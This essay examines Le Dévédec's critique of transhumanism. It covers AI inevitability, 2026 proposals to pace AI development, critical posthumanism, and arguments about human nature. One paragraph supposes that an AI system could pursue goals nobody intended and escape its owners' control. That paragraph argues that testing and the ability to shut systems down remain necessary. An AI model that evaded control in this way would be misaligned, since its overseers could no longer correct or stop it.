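Le Dévédec does not discuss AI policy in the essay, so what follows is an inference from his argument. If the advance of AI is not a natural event, it results from people's decisions. Companies choose how much to spend on training and when to release a model, and governments choose what to permit. An executive who calls the outcome inevitable ignores these choices and may benefit from doing so, because investors do not want to miss out on something inevitable and legislators see little point in resisting it.

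The executive may also be sincere. Each company can believe that a rival would go ahead if it stopped, and each may be right. But even if nobody can stop AI alone, people might be able to stop it together, and governments make treaties and laws partly for situations like this. Le Dévédec's criticism is useful here because it prompts us to ask what agreements are possible, and between whom, instead of accepting the prediction that AI can't be stopped.

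Warnings about AI may serve the same interests as promises, because a company that calls its future product dangerous also implies that it will be powerful. This suspicion appears in the title of DirectIndustry's interview with the AI researcher Laurence Devillers, *The Talk About Superintelligence Is Just Big Tech Marketing* (2025). Le Dévédec might well agree with Devillers, since he counts Harari's prediction among the sensational claims. But a commercial motive does not make a warning false, and a warning that leads to legislation has drawn people into politics.

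Le Dévédec says transhumanists fail to treat the pace of AI as a choice. Two calls in 2026 to slow AI development fit his account of inevitability badly, because the people who made them do treat it as a choice. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

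He would probably still find these proposals too modest. Amodei opposes a general pause, and a three-month delay would not settle what the technology is for or give the people who must live with it much say. According to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026), Trump's adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would bend regulation to their own advantage.

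Axios also lists Musk among the supporters of Amodei's earlier call, in September, for a slowdown. That support is in tension with his case for Neuralink, because if governments can slow AI down, an implant is not the only way to avoid domination by machines.

The largest gap in Le Dévédec's critique, as applied to AI, is that it leaves out the possibility of people losing control of the systems themselves. He describes firms and states using technology to shape everyone else, so his remedy is to give everyone else more power. But an AI system that pursued goals nobody intended could escape the control of a democratic owner as well as a capitalist one. A cooperative with no interest in growth would still have to test its models and be able to shut them down.

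Musk's implant is poor protection against that danger, since people gain little by connecting their brains to a machine they cannot control. Le Dévédec gives good reasons to refuse the connection, but those who refuse will still need reliable ways to control the machine.

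## How he separates transhumanism from critical posthumanism, and why he rejects both

Le Dévédec disagrees with two groups who refuse to merge with machines. Bioconservatives want to protect a fixed human nature. Critical posthumanists, a current in philosophy and the humanities, question the privileged place of the human and the line between human and non-human. He has written much less about the posthumanists, but they are harder for him to answer because they oppose most of what he opposes.

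### Two meanings of "posthuman"

Transhumanists use "posthuman" for the being they hope to create. Critical posthumanists are more interested in what comes after humanism, which they define as the belief that humans share a universal nature and have exceptional value. Herbrechter (2025), in *Posthumanisme Critique*, describes a philosophical movement that plays with the idea of a world no longer centred on humanity. The debate dates mainly from the 1980s and 1990s, when theorists wrote about cyborgs and prostheses. They then turned to digital technology and AI, and more recently to ecology and the feminist "new materialisms", whose supporters study how humans are entangled with other living things and matter.

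French usage adds to the confusion. In *L’avenir du posthumanisme ou les limites de l’humain*, the philosopher Jean-Michel Besnier (2023) uses *posthumanisme* both for a future in which humans have disappeared and for a system of values that would replace humanism. He also groups transhumanists with ecological thinkers such as Bruno Latour and Isabelle Stengers because, he says, they all want to end human supremacy, the transhumanists because they think humans are too feeble to keep it and the ecological thinkers because they think humans are too dangerous.

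The critical posthumanists whom Le Dévédec cites do not want to build a superior successor to humans. Cary Wolfe, in *What Is Posthumanism?* (2010), calls transhumanism an intensification of humanism, because its supporters still prize a rational mind that rises above its animal body. Rosi Braidotti admits in *Post humanisme. La vie au delà du moi*, the French version of the first chapter of *The Posthuman* (2013), that she is not fond of humanism or its idea of the human. She considers humanism complicit in genocide, but grants that it also carried enormous hopes of freedom. Francesca Ferrando, in *Philosophical Posthumanism* (2019), also wants to give up dualism, the habit of dividing the world into opposed pairs such as mind and body or nature and culture.

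Mind uploading shows how far apart transhumanism and critical posthumanism are. N. Katherine Hayles opened *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) with Hans Moravec's scenario of a robot surgeon transferring a human mind into a computer. She found it a nightmare, because she could not see how anyone could expect a mind to leave its body and remain the same. Le Dévédec would surely agree, so his hostility to her allies in critical posthumanism needs explaining.

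### The objection in *Sans limites*

Le Dévédec makes his case in about two pages of *Sans limites*, where he says he has no room for a thorough critique. He agrees that modern thinkers separated nature from culture too sharply, but he does not want to drop the distinction. He thinks many social scientists now want to drop it, along with the distinctions between human and non-human and between living and inert. He lists books by Wolfe, Braidotti and Ferrando in a footnote but quotes none of them.

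He takes his main argument from the philosopher Baptiste Morizot. The traditional division separates humans from everything else, which counts only as a means to human ends. People who think this way never have to deal with anything truly other than themselves. Supporters of a hybrid "post-nature" believe humans and nature have already mixed, so the division has lost its meaning. Morizot replies that they also avoid what is other than themselves, because they accept it only once it has mixed with humans enough to resemble them.

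Wolves, which Morizot has tracked and written about, can illustrate this. A farmer who sees a wolf only as a pest treats it as an obstacle. An official who sees the pack as part of a landscape that people already manage will fit collars and adjust the pack's size. Neither has to take the wolf's way of life seriously, but a shepherd does so by learning how the pack uses the valley and moving the flock accordingly.

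Le Dévédec applies the argument to capitalism, which he thinks recognises no otherness and ignores the border between nature and culture to take over every form of life. In his view, scholars who call that border meaningless therefore strengthen the capitalism they hope to fight. He also worries about the effect on politics, and cites Léna Balaud and Antoine Chopot, who ask whether people who dissolve the opposition between nature and society also lose what is specific to human politics. Without it, people might be unable to organise deliberate opposition to the damage capitalism does, and no other species can organise it for them.

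Patent law shows that the claim about capitalism is too simple. In 1980 the US Supreme Court let Ananda Chakrabarty, an engineer at General Electric, patent a bacterium he had modified to break down oil, because it did not occur in nature. In 2013 the court refused to let Myriad Genetics patent human genes that it had only isolated, because they were products of nature. Le Dévédec could use the Myriad case, since the refusal depended on a distinction between natural and made things. But General Electric benefited from the same distinction, and companies that want to own living things have good reason to keep it.

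He had written about such borders before, in *L'homme augmenté, la biomédecine et la nécessité de (re)penser la vie* (Le Dévédec, 2016). In that abstract, however, he writes that enhancement medicine and the transhumanists' idea of the posthuman call these borders into question, and he does not mention critical posthumanism.

Wolfe and Lafontaine (2021) offer him better support in *Par-delà humain et non-humain* (this is M. Wolfe, not Cary). They criticise the term "non-human", which scholars generally use for the material components of the world, whether physical, biological, social or technical, so that it covers a rock, a wolf and a telephone alike. Like the posthumanists, they question the modern dualisms, but they propose an "emergentist" materialism. Emergentists hold that new properties appear when matter is organised in certain ways, so a living thing can consist of ordinary matter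 and still differ from an inert one. With that view, Le Dévédec could keep his distinction without setting humans apart from nature.

### What posthumanists can answer

Herbrechter does not mention Le Dévédec, but his 2025 essays contain a reply. In *Vers la déconstruction du transhumanisme*, he writes that critical posthumanism has developed since the 1990s from feminist, decolonial and ecological thought, in opposition to transhumanism and neoliberal capitalism. He accuses transhumanists of wanting to eliminate otherness, which is much the same fault that Le Dévédec finds in posthumanists. Herbrechter thinks transhumanists want to do this by turning life into data that machines can use to predict what people will do. He adds that his target is humanism, not the human, and that humans keep a particular responsibility towards other beings.

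In *Qui était l'humain* he comes even closer to Le Dévédec. He asks what empathy he should feel for algorithms that enrich Musk and Zuckerberg and will never understand suffering. Animals have a stronger claim to his empathy, because humans share a biological existence with them.

He also discusses an art project in which Australian artists grew frog muscle in a gallery for eight weeks, flambéed it in calvados and ate it with the frogs they had spared present. People who oppose discrimination between species have reason to welcome such meat, since in theory nobody has to kill an animal for it. But Herbrechter also takes up the sociologist Jocelyne Porcher's objection that it separates humans further from nature. He warns that it could help bring about a world without animals, a worry that depends on seeing a difference between a frog and a dish of frog cells.

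Braidotti deals with capitalism more directly, arguing in *The Posthuman* that the global economy is itself post-anthropocentric because it brings every species under the rule of the market. Eight years later, Le Dévédec used nearly the same point against her side. She thinks critics need a better account of what humans share with other species, while he thinks they need to keep the distinction between humans and other species. His charge is therefore wrong about what these authors want, although their theory could still help people they oppose.

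Part of the charge therefore stands. Herbrechter would extend subjectivity, roughly the standing of someone who acts and matters, to technical objects, animals, plants and the planet. If a chatbot had such standing, the company that owned it might claim rights on its behalf. His remarks about algorithms suggest he would resist this, but he gives no rule against it. In *Posthumanisme Critique*, Herbrechter also acknowledges that scholars disagree about whether posthumanism is progressive or merely an ideology driven by technocapitalist interests.

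The fear for human politics is less convincing. In 2017 New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person, but people still make all the arguments on its behalf. The river has two representatives, one nominated by the government and one by the river's Māori tribes.

Le Dévédec is closer to critical posthumanism than his tone suggests. He borrows Stengers's phrase "the intrusion of Gaia" to describe how the Earth now disrupts human affairs. He also quotes the anthropologist Philippe Descola on the need for a revolution in political thought. Four pages later, he treats the title of Descola's best-known book, "beyond nature and culture", as a slogan for submission to capitalism.

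Le Dévédec and Herbrechter disagree more about humanism than about capitalism. Le Dévédec wants to widen humanism to include the living world, while Herbrechter thinks it is part of the problem. In *Qui était l'humain*, Herbrechter criticises "neohumanists", who trust in human nature and in a united humanity that only has to become ecological. Le Dévédec does hope for something like an ecological humanism, but he has no faith in human nature.

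### Why he does not defend human nature

In *Entre la sacralisation de la vie et l’essentialisation de la nature humaine*, Le Dévédec (2017) rejects the bioconservative appeal to human nature as a way to keep humans distinct. He concentrates on two Americans, the bioethicist Leon Kass and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama. Kass chaired President George W. Bush's bioethics council from 2001 to 2005, and Fukuyama was a member. In 2004 Fukuyama called transhumanism one of the world's most dangerous ideas.

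Kass argues that enhancement offends human dignity because it treats the body as raw material. Le Dévédec finds this argument useful against the trade in human tissue, since on this view people are their bodies and do not merely own them. But Kass believes that nature is not a sufficient moral guide, so he also relies on religion. He links the transhumanists' claim to do as they like with their bodies to the arguments for abortion, and he has suggested restoring the stigma on infidelity and promiscuity. Le Dévédec refuses to give up secular politics and the gains of feminism to stop enhancement.

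Fukuyama's argument is political. He thinks human nature limits which regimes can last, and that liberal democracy prevailed because it suits that nature best. A technology that changed human nature could therefore undermine democracy. Le Dévédec quotes the philosopher Gilbert Hottois, who objects that Fukuyama treats human nature as changeable when he warns about biotechnology but as a necessary essence when he justifies his preferred regime. Fukuyama has a fair answer, because genetic engineering might change human nature even if every political experiment has failed to.

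Le Dévédec's own objection is harder to answer. Following Castoriadis, he understands democracy as the capacity to question society's existing institutions. Anyone who derives a particular regime from human nature puts it beyond question and so depoliticises it, just as transhumanists depoliticise violence and climate change.

He has more sympathy for Jürgen Habermas, whose criticism of genetic enhancement concerns power between people and does not rely on a fixed human essence. Parents who design a child's genes have a power over the child that the child can never have over them, and Habermas fears that this would damage the equality between generations on which democracy depends.

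Le Dévédec's language is not always so careful. In a 2016 piece for Le Figaro, which Gènéthique quotes, he complains that transhumanists refuse an "authentically human life", one that people should share instead of augmenting. This sounds a little like Kass. Le Dévédec probably means a way of living together rather than a biological essence, since he also urges people to become more humane before they become more than human. But he would then have to explain who decides which ways of living together are authentic.

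### A political ecology of life

Le Dévédec's alternative is a "political ecology of life and the living". He wants to recover autonomy in Castoriadis's sense, but he thinks modern thinkers misunderstood it by treating political freedom as an escape from biological life. Drawing on the sociologist Michel Freitag and the philosopher Georges Canguilhem, he argues that living things already have some freedom because they develop their own norms and do not merely follow physical regularities. Human freedom would then grow out of life, so people would not have to leave the body behind to be free.

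Le Dévédec takes the idea of ecology as a "declaration of interdependence" from the essayist Pierre Madelin. It means that people depend on one another, on other species and on the places where they live, and that nature and culture shape each other while remaining distinct. He takes up the ecofeminist demand to reclaim nature and the body as things to look after, and adds care, mutual aid and prudence as political values. He follows Castoriadis in treating self-limitation as part of autonomy, and degrowth thinkers in holding that an economy cannot grow forever on a finite planet.

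In a footnote, he refers to the engineer Philippe Bihouix's "low-tech" approach to technology, which favours tools that are simple, durable, repairable and sparing with scarce materials. This is his most definite test, and a brain implant that has to be inserted by a robot would do badly on it. So would MRI scanners, which use superconducting magnets cooled by liquid helium, but he surely does not want hospitals to give them up.

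Laboratory meat is hard to judge by Le Dévédec's principles. Respect for the planet's limits counts in its favour if producers can make it with less land and lower emissions than livestock farming, and so does care for animals. Interdependence counts against it for Porcher's reasons, and so does the low-tech principle, because growing the meat requires sterile equipment and a carefully controlled supply of nutrients. Le Dévédec does not say which principle should prevail.

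He could reply that the choice belongs to citizens, and that a sociologist who listed the permitted machines would take away the autonomy he defends. That is a good answer, but it commits him to accepting decisions he dislikes. Suppose an assembly debates fairly and votes to fund a drug that lets everyone manage on four hours of sleep. He must either accept the vote or say that the citizens have misunderstood freedom, and then his standard does not come from their decision.

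Castoriadis accepted this risk and called democracy a tragic regime, because no outside rule protects people from their own excesses. Le Dévédec could still speak against the drug before the vote, and ask the assembly whether people who preferred to sleep could keep their jobs.
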